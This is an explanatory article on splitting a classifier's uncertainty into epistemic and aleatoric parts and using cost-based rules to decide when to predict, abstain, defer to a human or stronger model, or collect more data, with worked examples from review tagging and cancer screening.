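# Routing a classifier's decisions by type of uncertainty: when to automate, collect data, ask a human or abstain

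## Two reasons a classifier can be unsure, and four possible responses

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a restaurant review or a chest X-ray, and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. Some of its answers will be wrong, so whoever uses it must decide which answers to act on and what to do with the rest. The usual method is to act only when the model's confidence is above a set threshold. Researchers have proposed a finer scheme that separates two causes of low confidence and assigns a different response to each combination of them. The model may have learned too little about that kind of input during training, or the input itself may not contain enough information to determine the label.

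Most classifiers output a list of probabilities, one per label, that add up to 1. The label with the highest probability becomes the prediction, and its probability is the confidence. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what this number leaves out with the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might give a 60% probability that the reviewer liked the service. Perhaps its training data held few hedged phrases like "I suppose", in which case more examples would move the figure clearly up or down. Or the sentence may be lukewarm, and competent readers would still disagree about it however many reviews the model had seen. Paying for more data would help only in the first case, and the 60% doesn't show which case applies.

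### The two uncertainties

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and suitable further information could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however good the model is, because the input does not determine the label. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili is at fifty-fifty on both. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word (it means head), but no reference work would help predict the coin flip. Total uncertainty is how unsure the final prediction is, whatever the cause, and it is the same in both cases.

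A companion paper makes the distinction exact. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, imagine infinitely many competent annotators, the people who label examples, all judging the same input. Write q(y) for the share of them who choose label y, and p(y) for the model's probability of that label. Then

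aleatoric uncertainty = H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

epistemic uncertainty = KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The first quantity, the entropy, is zero when all the annotators agree and largest when they split evenly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's output matches the annotators' shares and grows as the output moves away from them. In the waiter example, with only two labels, the model gives 60% to positive and 40% to not positive. If readers would also split 60–40, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.67 (in natural logarithms) and the epistemic uncertainty is zero, because the model has nothing left to learn about the sentence. If every reader would call it positive, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. The entropy of the model's own output, a common measure of total uncertainty, is 0.67 in both cases.

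In practice, nobody observes q. A builder has at most a few labels per input and often uses the spread among them, called annotator disagreement, as a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty. Other papers also define the two quantities in conflicting ways.

Whether uncertainty counts as removable depends on the model's inputs. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a fair die. If the model has no measurements of the throw, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If it has the starting position and every rotation, the outcome becomes predictable, at least in principle. The waiter sentence might likewise stop being ambiguous if the model were also given the reviewer's star rating. So "irreducible" means irreducible with the current inputs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both uncertainties together, offers a rule of thumb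 for choosing between two ways of gathering information for a whole dataset. It suggests labelling more examples where epistemic uncertainty dominates, and measuring more about each example where aleatoric uncertainty dominates, if there is anything promising left to measure.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a weather model that forecasts a 70% chance of rain on several days; if it is well calibrated, it rains on roughly 70% of them. Calibration is useful, but it does not show why a model is unsure. Suppose a model gives each of a thousand reviews a 60% chance of being positive, and 600 turn out positive. The model is perfectly calibrated whether readers would split 60–40 on every review, or 600 are plainly positive and 400 plainly negative but the model cannot tell them apart.

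An ensemble, which is several models trained for the same task, can help separate such cases because disagreement among the models is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For example, five models might put the chance that one review is positive at 58, 61, 60, 59 and 62%, and the chance that another is positive at 20, 90, 50, 80 and 60%. Both sets average 60%, but only the second suggests that the training data didn't settle the question. Mukherjee and colleagues use a version that takes less compute, in which five small predictors share one text encoder and the variance of their outputs measures epistemic uncertainty. A separate output, trained to predict annotator disagreement, measures aleatoric uncertainty.

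### Answering, abstaining and deferring

The source of a classifier's uncertainty can matter when the system is able to refuse or delay a decision, or take steps to reduce that uncertainty. If the system must answer in every case, Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, the source might be irrelevant, and Bayesian statisticians often use this argument to defend using a single probability.

In selective prediction, the simplest such arrangement, the model answers some cases and withholds an answer on the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. If a model receives 1,000 reviews, answers 800 and gets 40 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. Requiring more confidence before the model answers usually lowers coverage and is meant to lower risk too. However, *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, says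 that confidence has a stable meaning only if the model is calibrated on the cases it receives in use.

When a classifier is unsure about a case, it can abstain or defer. If it abstains, it gives no answer and a fallback applies. For example, a review site might show the review without a sentiment tag. If it defers, it passes the case to a person or a stronger model to decide. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) compares the training objectives for these two options and finds that they differ in only one way. Abstaining adds a fixed penalty, while deferring adds the next decision-maker's loss on that case. The objectives would be equivalent if that loss were the same on every case. Deferring sarcastic reviews helps little if the moderator misreads sarcasm as often as the model does, and a fixed penalty can't account for that.

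The meanings of "deferral" and "abstention" vary between papers. *GLiDE* uses "deferral" for a threshold that the user imposes after the model produces its probabilities, and "abstention" for an "I don't know" option that the model has learned to choose.

### From the reject option to two kinds of uncertainty

The idea of letting a classifier decline is almost seventy years old. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read characters distorted by poor printing or device noise, and sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. The computer-vision bibliography VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* lists it as the first use of rejection in classification. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then gave an optimum rule for rejecting, based on comparing confidence with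 the penalty for rejecting, and a general relation between errors and rejects. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener laid the foundations of the modern theory in 2010 by working out how much coverage a model must give up to reach a target accuracy, and Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep neural networks in 2017. The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have a different origin, which Gruber and colleagues trace from historical writing about two notions of probability, stable frequency and degree of belief, through Hora's 1996 work on uncertainty in modelling, to machine learning papers by Senge and colleagues in 2014, Gal in 2016, and Kendall and Gal in 2017.

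Between Chow and those papers, researchers had already split rejection into two types. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the results. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, so more training data of the same kind may not help. Novelty rejection covers inputs too unlike the training data. Such inputs can come from a broken sensor, an adversary or distribution shift, which is a change between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use.

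Ambiguity roughly corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty and novelty to epistemic uncertainty, but some ambiguity is epistemic. Hendrickx and colleagues give two causes of ambiguity. The input may not determine the label, which is aleatoric, or the model may be too simple for the task, for instance if it draws a straight line between classes whose true boundary curves. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count the second cause as epistemic, since a better choice of model would remove it. A system with an ambiguity detector and a novelty detector therefore does not yet have the two measurements that the four-way scheme needs.

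The survey also explains that most common classifiers learn only how labels depend on inputs, not which inputs were common in training. Their confidence scores therefore support ambiguity rejection but give little protection against unfamiliar cases.

### The four groups

When both uncertainties are measured, each prediction falls into one of four groups. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a response for each group, and their labels are in brackets.

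| | Low aleatoric uncertainty | High aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low epistemic uncertainty** | Low-low: automate (TRUST) | High-aleatoric: send to human review (REVIEW) |
| **High epistemic uncertainty** | High-epistemic: collect training data (DATA) | High-high: abstain or escalate to an expert (ABSTAIN) |

"The service was fantastic and the food was very good" falls in the low-low group, where the proposal is to accept the model's answer. The risk is a confident error, since a wrong answer with two low uncertainty scores would not be flagged. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce an example in which an image classifier wrongly labelled an image as a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence.

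The high-epistemic group contains errors caused by missing knowledge. One review praised the lobster macaroni and called the service terrible. The customer's opinion of each is clear, but the model had been trained on too few mixed reviews and got the overall verdict wrong. "Not bad, not great, just okay I suppose" fell into the same group. Mukherjee and colleagues attributed this to hedged language that was rare in training, which is the first of the two explanations for the waiter sentence. Collecting data improves a later version of the model but leaves today's review without a label, so a working system also needs a second response for the current case.

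One review in the high-aleatoric group consists of the single word "Disappointing." The five predictors correctly agreed that it was negative, but readers could differ over how severe it is or what it refers to. The reason for human review here is that the classifier could present a contested answer as settled, not that the answer is probably wrong, since the model was more accurate in this group than in any other. It is less clear whether one reviewer can solve this problem, because a single reader only adds one more opinion.

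The high-high group includes remarks such as "Been there many times.", which states a fact and expresses no sentiment. The predictors disagree on these remarks, and people would too. Nobody can decide such cases, so a forced label is close to a guess.

In the companion paper, Mukherjee and colleagues apply the same table to question answering. They place "What is the capital of Burundi?" in the high-epistemic group, "Is this movie better?" in the high-aleatoric group and "What is the meaning of life?" in the group that is high in both.

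The pairing of causes with responses is less strict than it looks in the table. For high aleatoric uncertainty, the paper on restaurant reviews also suggests telling the user that the text is ambiguous, or abstaining. Software agents need a different set of responses. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that handle retail and airline requests using tools. If a customer asks for a "later" flight, only the customer can explain what that means, but the agent can check seat availability in the database. The system generates several readings of what the user wants and compares the next action for each. If the readings lead to different actions, it asks the user. If they agree but the right action is still unclear, it looks up the facts. Otherwise, it acts. On a standard benchmark, the system completed an average of 28.17% of tasks across the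 two domains, 4.57 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

Li and colleagues call the first kind of doubt aleatoric and the second epistemic, although one question to the customer can remove the first. They use the terms as working labels for where the missing information is. In their analysis of 19,022 agent steps, the missing information was on the user's side in only 10.9% of cases, so an agent that always asked the customer would usually ask the wrong party.

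## Choosing an action from its costs

The table of four groups lists a response to each kind of uncertainty but leaves out costs, which can change the best response. If a wrong sentiment tag costs a review site one cent and asking a moderator costs fifty, the site should publish the model's guess instead of asking, no matter how unsure the model is or why. A builder can account for costs by estimating what each available action would cost on average for a given case and choosing the cheapest.

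### Answer or abstain

Take a system that can only answer or abstain. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a correct answer nothing and an abstention d. If the model gives its top label a probability of p, and that probability is right, the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, so the rule is:

abstain when p < 1 − d

Chow published this optimum rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong tag costs the review site $2 in complaints and an untagged review costs it 60 cents. Dividing 60 cents by $2 gives d = 0.30, so the site should tag a review only when the model is at least 70% confident. The model is 60% confident about the waiter sentence, so the site leaves it untagged. Hendrickx and colleagues list three costs, C_c for a correct answer, C_r for a rejection and C_e for an error. With these, the same comparison gives a confidence threshold of (C_e − C_r) / (C_e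 − C_c).

With two labels, the top probability is always at least 0.5, so choosing the more likely label costs at most 0.5 on average. A system should therefore never abstain if d, the cost of abstaining, is above 0.5. With ten labels, the limit is 0.9.

To apply the rule, a model only has to be accurate about which side of the threshold a case falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and d = 0.2, where once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference to the decision whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

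But errors in the probabilities do harm near the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds make sense if a model is overconfident in one class and underconfident in another, since no single threshold suits both. Hendrickx and colleagues also call Chow's rule inappropriate for estimated probabilities, and prefer a method by Tortorella that sets the threshold using the classifier's measured true and false positive rates.

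An organisation often can't specify d, and may find it easier to set a maximum error rate or a minimum share of cases that the model must answer. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that these versions of the problem lead to the same strategy, a threshold on the expected loss of each case. Choosing a maximum error rate therefore sets d indirectly.

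In all these versions, only total uncertainty matters. Acting on a 60% probability has an expected loss of 0.40 whether the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned or from an ambiguous sentence, so a system with just these two actions gains nothing by separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Adding a stronger decider

The distinction starts to matter when the system can also defer. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, compare three actions, with two fixed prices. Deferring carries a fee α for the stronger model's computation or the expert's time, and abstaining carries a penalty β. Irreducible loss (IL) is the expected loss on a case that even a perfect predictor would suffer, and reducible loss (RL) is the extra expected loss from using this model instead. The costs are:

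- predict: IL + RL
- defer: IL + α
- abstain: β

The cheapest action follows from comparing them in pairs. Predicting and deferring both include the irreducible loss, so it cancels, and deferring beats predicting when RL > α. In other words, the stronger decider is worth its fee only if it removes more loss than the fee adds. What remains is to compare the winner with abstaining:

- If RL > α, abstain when IL > β − α, and otherwise defer.
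- If RL ≤ α, abstain when IL + RL > β, and otherwise predict.

The second line is Chow's rule again, with β in place of d.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a wrong tag, 0.05 to a moderator's time and 0.30 to leaving a review untagged. The losses below are invented averages over many similar reviews, with one row for each of the four groups.

| Group | IL | RL | Cost of predicting | Cost of deferring | Cheapest if β = 0.30 | Cheapest if β = 0.50 |
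|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-low | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | Predict | Predict |
| High-epistemic | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.08 | Defer | Defer |
| High-aleatoric | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.45 | Abstain | Predict |
| High-high | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | Abstain | Defer |

The second and third rows have almost equal total losses, 0.43 and 0.42, so Chow's rule with d = 0.30 would leave both kinds of review untagged, at a cost of 0.30 each. Measuring the losses separately shows that sending a high-epistemic review to a moderator costs only 0.08, a saving of 0.22. A site shouldn't send every doubtful review to a moderator, however, because a high-aleatoric review costs 0.45 when sent and 0.30 when left untagged.

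The last column shows that the group alone doesn't determine the action. The reviews and the model are unchanged, but the penalty for leaving a review untagged has risen, perhaps because the site now sorts its search results by sentiment. This changes the action for two of the four groups. The high-aleatoric reviews switch once β passes 0.42, and the high-high reviews switch once it passes 0.45.

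Deferring costs at least the fee α, even on a case with no irreducible loss, so it is never the lowest-cost action when α is above the penalty β. With a fee of 0.35 and a penalty of 0.30, the site should also leave the reviews with high epistemic uncertainty untagged, even though a moderator would get nearly all of them right.

Peale and colleagues summarise their method as predicting when uncertainty is low, deferring when reducible loss is high and abstaining when irreducible loss is high. This summary is less precise than their rule, which can defer a case with high irreducible loss, as it does with the high-high reviews at β = 0.50. What counts as high depends on the penalties for deferring and abstaining. In the example, reducible loss is high above 0.05. For cases above that threshold, irreducible loss is high above 0.25 with the first abstention penalty and above 0.45 with the second.

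The rule rests on a strong assumption about the stronger decider, which Peale and colleagues call an oracle. It knows the true distribution of labels for every input. It does not know which label will turn out to apply today. If 60% of readers would call a review negative, 30% neutral and 10% positive, the oracle knows those shares, answers "negative" and still disagrees with 40% of readers, which is where an irreducible loss of 0.40 comes from. (A model that answered "neutral" would disagree with 70% of them, which gives the reducible loss of 0.30 in the last row.)

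A moderator reading that review is a less powerful resource than the oracle. Peale and colleagues suggest treating a human expert as one random draw from the label distribution and replacing the oracle's loss with the expert's. Two randomly chosen readers disagree about this review 54% of the time, so the cost of deferring would be 0.59 instead of 0.45, and the site should leave the review untagged even at β = 0.50. Deferring to a moderator with blind spots could have an even higher cost.

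The total and irreducible losses also can't be observed directly for a single review. Peale and colleagues estimate them as averages over groups of similar predictions, using several human labels per input. In their tests on real datasets, the two losses were so closely correlated that separating them helped little.

### When one mistake is worse than another

So far every wrong answer has cost the same. In cancer screening, a missed tumour does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs 20, a false alarm costs 1, and withholding the result to repeat the scan costs 0.5. If p is now the probability of cancer, the expected costs are:

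- report no cancer: 20p
- report cancer: 1 − p
- withhold the result: 0.5

Expected cost is lowest for reporting no cancer when p is below 2.5%, for reporting cancer when p is above 50%, and for withholding the result in between. Clearing a patient therefore requires 97.5% confidence, while flagging one requires only 50%. If a scan has a 10% probability of cancer, the model is 90% confident that the patient is healthy, but reporting no cancer has an expected cost of 2, compared with 0.9 for reporting cancer and 0.5 for repeating the scan. If a missed cancer had the same cost as a false alarm and abstaining still had a cost of 0.5, Chow's rule would never withhold a result.

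Hendrickx and colleagues mention such differences in cost as one reason for giving each class its own threshold, though this requires more computation and data. The low threshold also requires the model's probability estimates to be more accurate. Estimating 2% when the true probability is 4% would seem a trivial error in most settings, but here it means that a patient who should have had a second scan goes home without one.

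In the three-action rule, unequal costs enter through the loss, and they can change which cases have any reducible loss. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain kind of scan have cancer. If the system has to give an answer, the best one is to raise the alarm, at an expected cost of 0.8, which is the irreducible loss. A model that puts the probability at 1% clears these patients, at an expected cost of 4, so its reducible loss is 3.2. A model that puts it at 60% is also badly wrong, but its reducible loss is zero because it raises the alarm, as a perfect predictor would.

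The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the earlier formula for epistemic uncertainty, is similar for the two models (0.43 and 0.33), so deferring cases based on it would mean paying radiologists to confirm alarms that the second model already raises correctly. Routing should instead depend on how much loss the model's ignorance causes under the loss function in use.

Those costs may change after the system is built, for example when a hospital gains or loses a radiologist. Peale and colleagues store the label data for each group of predictions and apply the loss and the two costs only when making a decision, so new costs require no retraining. A router trained to predict reducible loss under one set of costs must be retrained when they change.

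### Three assignments that conflict

The published schemes disagree about when to involve a person. Mukherjee and colleagues send high-aleatoric cases to people and use high-epistemic cases to guide data collection. Peale and colleagues do nearly the reverse, sending cases with high reducible loss to an expert or a stronger model and abstaining on cases with high irreducible loss. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photographed object. They would ask a human if the object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model, and take a new picture if something blocks the view, because passing the old one to a human "does not lead to better outcomes".

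| Scheme | High epistemic uncertainty | High aleatoric uncertainty | What a person is there to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Collect training data | Human review | Authority to make a judgement call |
| Peale and colleagues | Defer to an expert or stronger model | Abstain, or ask the user to clarify | Knowledge |
| de Jong and colleagues | Ask a human or another model | Take a new picture | Knowledge, with a new observation coming from the camera |

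Much of the conflict comes from different ideas of what the person contributes. Peale and colleagues, like de Jong and colleagues, want someone who knows more than the model. A birdwatcher can name a species that the classifier has never seen, and that knowledge removes reducible loss. It doesn't help when a branch hides the bird in a photograph, because the birdwatcher can't see the bird either.

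A new observation can reduce the aleatoric loss, which is irreducible only for the old photograph. Taking another photograph is therefore a fourth action, with its own cost. Suppose the hidden bird has the losses in the high-aleatoric row, 0.40 and 0.02, and that another photograph would cost 0.10 and reduce them to 0.02 and 0.01. The total cost of photographing the bird again would then be 0.13, less than half the 0.30 for abstaining. A system limited to the three standard actions could not choose this option. Peale and colleagues partly allow for it, since they include asking the user for clarification as a possible step after abstaining, but a fixed β does not reflect how much a particular question would help.

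The third contribution Mukherjee and colleagues have in mind is settling what they call "a judgment call". This would lead to few corrections. The model was right on 85.7% of the high-aleatoric reviews and 56.6% of the high-epistemic ones, so a flawless reviewer given 100 of each could correct about 14 errors in the first group and 43 in the second.

If wrong labels are the only cost, then, the scheme sends its reviewers to the group with the fewest mistakes. It can still be the right choice when someone must be accountable for the decision. When a platform removes a post that half its users find offensive, neither more knowledge nor a second look will settle the label, but the person who posted it may be owed a decision by someone who can give reasons and hear an appeal. A builder who wants this has to include it as a cost, for instance by adding a penalty whenever the model decides a contested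 case on its own. The three-action rule has no such penalty, so on a contested case with a low reducible loss it will always choose predicting or abstaining over sending the case to a moderator.

A fourth proposal seems to contradict all three. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, argue that the classical reject option covers only aleatoric uncertainty because it assumes that the true probabilities are known. Their predictor abstains only when its expected regret, meaning its reducible loss, exceeds a set cost. With a cost of 0.05, it would abstain on the example's high-epistemic reviews, where Peale and colleagues defer, and answer the high-aleatoric ones, where they abstain at β = 0.30. It would also predict the result of a coin flip, since no other predictor could do better.

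Franc and Paplham assign a cost of RL to answering and a fixed cost to rejecting. Adding IL to both does not change which is smaller, and it removes part of the contradiction, because the comparison becomes IL + RL against IL plus a fixed cost, which is the choice between predicting and deferring. Their "reject" therefore suits a system in which somebody better informed takes over the rejected cases. Without such a person, the classifier still answers cases that nobody could predict reliably, whenever their RL is below the fixed cost.

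Paplhám and colleagues have since shown how the two kinds of abstention are related. They consider a system that can only answer or abstain, and that must answer as many cases as possible while keeping both its average loss and its average reducible loss within set limits. The best rule is to abstain when

(1 − λ) · IL + λ · RL

exceeds a threshold, for some λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ this is Chow's rule, and at λ = 1 it is Franc and Paplham's. The weight on reducible loss is never smaller than the weight on irreducible loss, so under these goals a system should not abstain on ambiguity alone and ignore what the model lacks.

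### Deciding today's case while the data comes in

Collecting data doesn't decide the present case, so every case with high epistemic uncertainty also needs an action to take until the retrained model is ready. For collecting the data, Mukherjee and colleagues advise prioritizing active learning, which selects the inputs whose labels should help most in retraining.

Choosing which inputs to label and choosing what to do with an input in the meantime depend on different quantities. Paplhám and colleagues explain that the ideal score for active learning measures how one more label would change a newly trained model's error across all inputs, whereas reducible loss concerns the present model's error on one input. A review in a dialect that the site sees once a year may have a large reducible loss, yet labelling it may barely improve the next model. An ordinary review could be worth labelling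 because thousands like it will follow, even if the model's answer on it is probably right. A system that uses a single score both to choose inputs to label and to decide which cases are safe to answer will do at least one of those jobs badly.

The site can use the three-action rule to choose what to do until the model is retrained. For the high-epistemic reviews in the example, letting the model's answer stand costs 0.43 per review, leaving them untagged costs 0.30, and sending them to a moderator costs 0.08. Mukherjee and colleagues write that "a human would easily label this correctly" in such a case, which is a good reason to ask one now. If no moderator is available, the site should withhold the tag unless a missing tag costs more than 0.43.

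A moderator's label can also go into the training set, so one payment may cover both needs. Whether more labels are worth buying also depends on what the site does with these reviews in the meantime. Suppose the site sends them to a moderator at 0.08 each, and buys 500 extra labels at 0.05 each, for 25 in total. If retraining cuts the reducible loss on these reviews from 0.40 to 0.10, the site saves nothing, because predicting would still cost 0.13. Predicting costs less than a moderator only once the reducible loss falls below 0.05. If it fell to 0.01, predicting would cost 0.04, so the site would save 0.04 per review and recover the 25 it spent on labels after 625 reviews.

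## Measuring the two uncertainties

The three-action rule requires two numbers for each case, its irreducible loss and its reducible loss, but a classifier outputs a single list of probabilities. A builder can get more information by comparing several models, adding outputs to one model, measuring how unfamiliar an input is, or collecting several human labels for the same inputs. Most of these methods produce scores such as entropy rather than losses, so they can rank cases but don't show how much loss a given score corresponds to.

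In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that splitting the entropy of a prediction into aleatoric and epistemic parts is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. Two methods may therefore score the same review differently even if neither contains a mistake.

### Comparing several predictions

The most common method starts by training an ensemble of perhaps five networks on the same data from different random starting points, then running each case through all of them. Dropout is a substitute that needs only one trained network. It switches off random parts of the network during training, and if the builder leaves it on afterwards, repeated runs on the same input give slightly different predictions.

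Write p₁ to p_M for the M predictions and p̄ for their average. The entropy decomposition is then:

total uncertainty = H(p̄)

aleatoric uncertainty = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

The aleatoric part is how unsure the members are on average, and the epistemic part is the additional uncertainty that comes from their disagreement. The table shows the results of the formulas for two pairs of models and for the two five-model ensembles from the introduction. Entropies are calculated with natural logarithms.

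| Members' probabilities of "positive" | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.58, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59, 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | under 0.001 |
| 0.20, 0.90, 0.50, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.538 | 0.135 |

If both members of a two-model ensemble give a class a probability of 0.50, all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.50, so the total uncertainty is the same. But almost all of it now counts as epistemic, because each prediction is nearly certain and the two disagree.

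The epistemic score measures how far the members are from their own average, whereas the definition in the introduction measured how far the model is from the annotators. The two can differ completely. Suppose all five members give 0.50 for a review that every reader would call positive. The decomposition gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.693 and an epistemic uncertainty of zero, while the definition gives the reverse. An ensemble reveals missing knowledge only when it makes the members disagree, and members with the same training data and design can all lack the same knowledge.

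Bayesian theory partly justifies the method. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains that the spread of predictions narrows around the truth as data accumulates, if the family of models contains the true relation between inputs and labels and the computation is accurate enough. The paper adds that builders often cannot check the first condition, and often cannot meet the second with large networks.

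The quality of the uncertainty estimates therefore depends heavily on how different the members are. Gillis and Trappenberg find that the strongest estimates come from separately trained full networks, which can reach different solutions to the same task. In a comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, an ensemble of five took five times the training, running time and memory of a single model. Running a single model fifty times with dropout needed no extra training or memory but took fifty times as long to produce a prediction.

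### Learning the noise

Logits are the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) proposed a network that outputs a mean and a variance for each logit instead of a fixed value. The mean and variance define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the variance serves as the aleatoric score. To make a prediction, the system runs the input through the network once, draws many sets of logits from the distributions, converts each set to probabilities and averages them. Drawing logits takes far less computation than running the network, so the method adds little time.

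*Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (2023) describes this as noise that depends on the input. The network can learn it from ordinary data with one label per example. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes a training procedure that computes the standard cross-entropy loss from the averaged probabilities. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

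Suppose a review's logit for "positive" is 2 higher than its logit for "negative". Without noise, the probability of "positive" is 0.88. If noise gives the difference a standard deviation of 4, the average probability falls to about 0.68. The noise cuts the loss from 2.1 to 1.1 when the recorded label is "negative", but raises it from 0.13 to 0.39 when the label is "positive". Training therefore tends to increase the variance on kinds of review whose labels are hard to predict.

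However, the loss depends only on the averaged probability. A logit difference of 0.74 with no noise also gives about 0.68, so the label can't be used to tell which of the two descriptions is right. A high variance may also mean that the network has failed to learn a pattern, since that too makes labels look unpredictable.

Gaussian logits supply only the aleatoric score, so the builder needs another method for the epistemic one. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) combine Gaussian logits with dropout in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They run each input through the network 30 times, with different parts switched off each time, and average over the logit noise within each run. Differences between the 30 averaged predictions indicate epistemic uncertainty.

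### Measuring distance from the training data

Another approach treats epistemic uncertainty as unfamiliarity. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) introduced a method, DDU, that needs one network and one run per input:

1. Train a classifier with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input. Together, these roughly preserve distances between inputs.
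2. Run the training examples through the network and record their features, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits. Fit one Gaussian to the features of each class.
3. For a new input, add up the density of the class Gaussians at its features. A low density means that few training examples were similar, so epistemic uncertainty is high.
4. Use the entropy of the classifier's output as the aleatoric score.

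*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) applies the same steps to each pixel of an image, using only one mean and one covariance matrix per class. The original DDU paper found that the method performed as well as ensembles in various settings, with much less computation.

The entropy in the last step is a valid aleatoric score only for inputs that resemble the training data, because a classifier can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. A system should therefore check the density first.

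Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect proxy for reducible loss. A positive review in an unusual dialect may be far from the training examples and still get the right label. The review that praised the lobster macaroni and criticised the service uses ordinary words, so its features could be close to those of many training reviews even though the model got it wrong. If the model is too simple for the task, its errors may occur where training data is plentiful, and measuring density would not reveal them.

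A related method, DUQ, measures the distance between an input's features and the centre of each class. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty, treats this distance as a measure of total uncertainty and doesn't split it into two parts. DUQ therefore can't sort cases into the four groups by itself.

### Why evidential networks are disputed

Evidential networks are designed to estimate both uncertainties from one run of one network. They output a distribution over possible label probabilities instead of a single probability for each label. This is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per label. With two labels, parameters of (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give an average probability of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.22 for (2, 2) and 0.025 for (200, 200). The average is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread is meant to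 capture epistemic uncertainty.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the usual training methods don't reward a network for giving a spread that matches its epistemic uncertainty. A network can learn probabilities from a training set because the labels of many similar inputs show how often each class occurs. But epistemic uncertainty is a property of the learner, not the inputs, so the labels contain no examples of the right spread.

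One training method averages an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution. With squared error on a coin toss, where heads is 1 and tails is 0, a firm prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whichever side lands up. A prediction divided equally between 0.3 and 0.7 has an average loss of 0.29, although its mean is also 0.5. Spreading the prediction always adds to the loss, so the best distribution is a single point. After seven heads in ten tosses, the learner would give the probability of heads as 0.7 with complete certainty, just as it would after 7,000 heads in 10,000.

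Evidential methods usually counter this by adding a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution, but the builder has to choose its weight. Bengs and colleagues prove that a weight that is too small leaves the learner certain from the start, and one that is too large keeps it uncertain however much data it receives. In a simulation with 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, they measured the learner's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 9.97. On the same kind of data, the result was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 4.87 with 0.1 and 8.19 with 10, so the difference came from the weight.

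When a learner has learned that a coin's probability of heads is exactly 0.5, concentrating its prediction there barely lowers its loss. The penalty can then make it output a wide distribution even though it has nothing left to learn. This would make a purely ambiguous case appear to a router to need more data or a better-informed decider.

A follow-up paper, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024), covers a wider range of these methods, including ones for predicting quantities and counts. It finds problems with whether training converges and whether it has a unique solution, and concludes that the epistemic scores are relative, not absolute. A relative score could help a site choose which reviews to send to a moderator first, but it can't show whether a particular review's reducible loss is above the moderator's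 fee of 0.05. Researchers continue to develop the approach, for example in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026).

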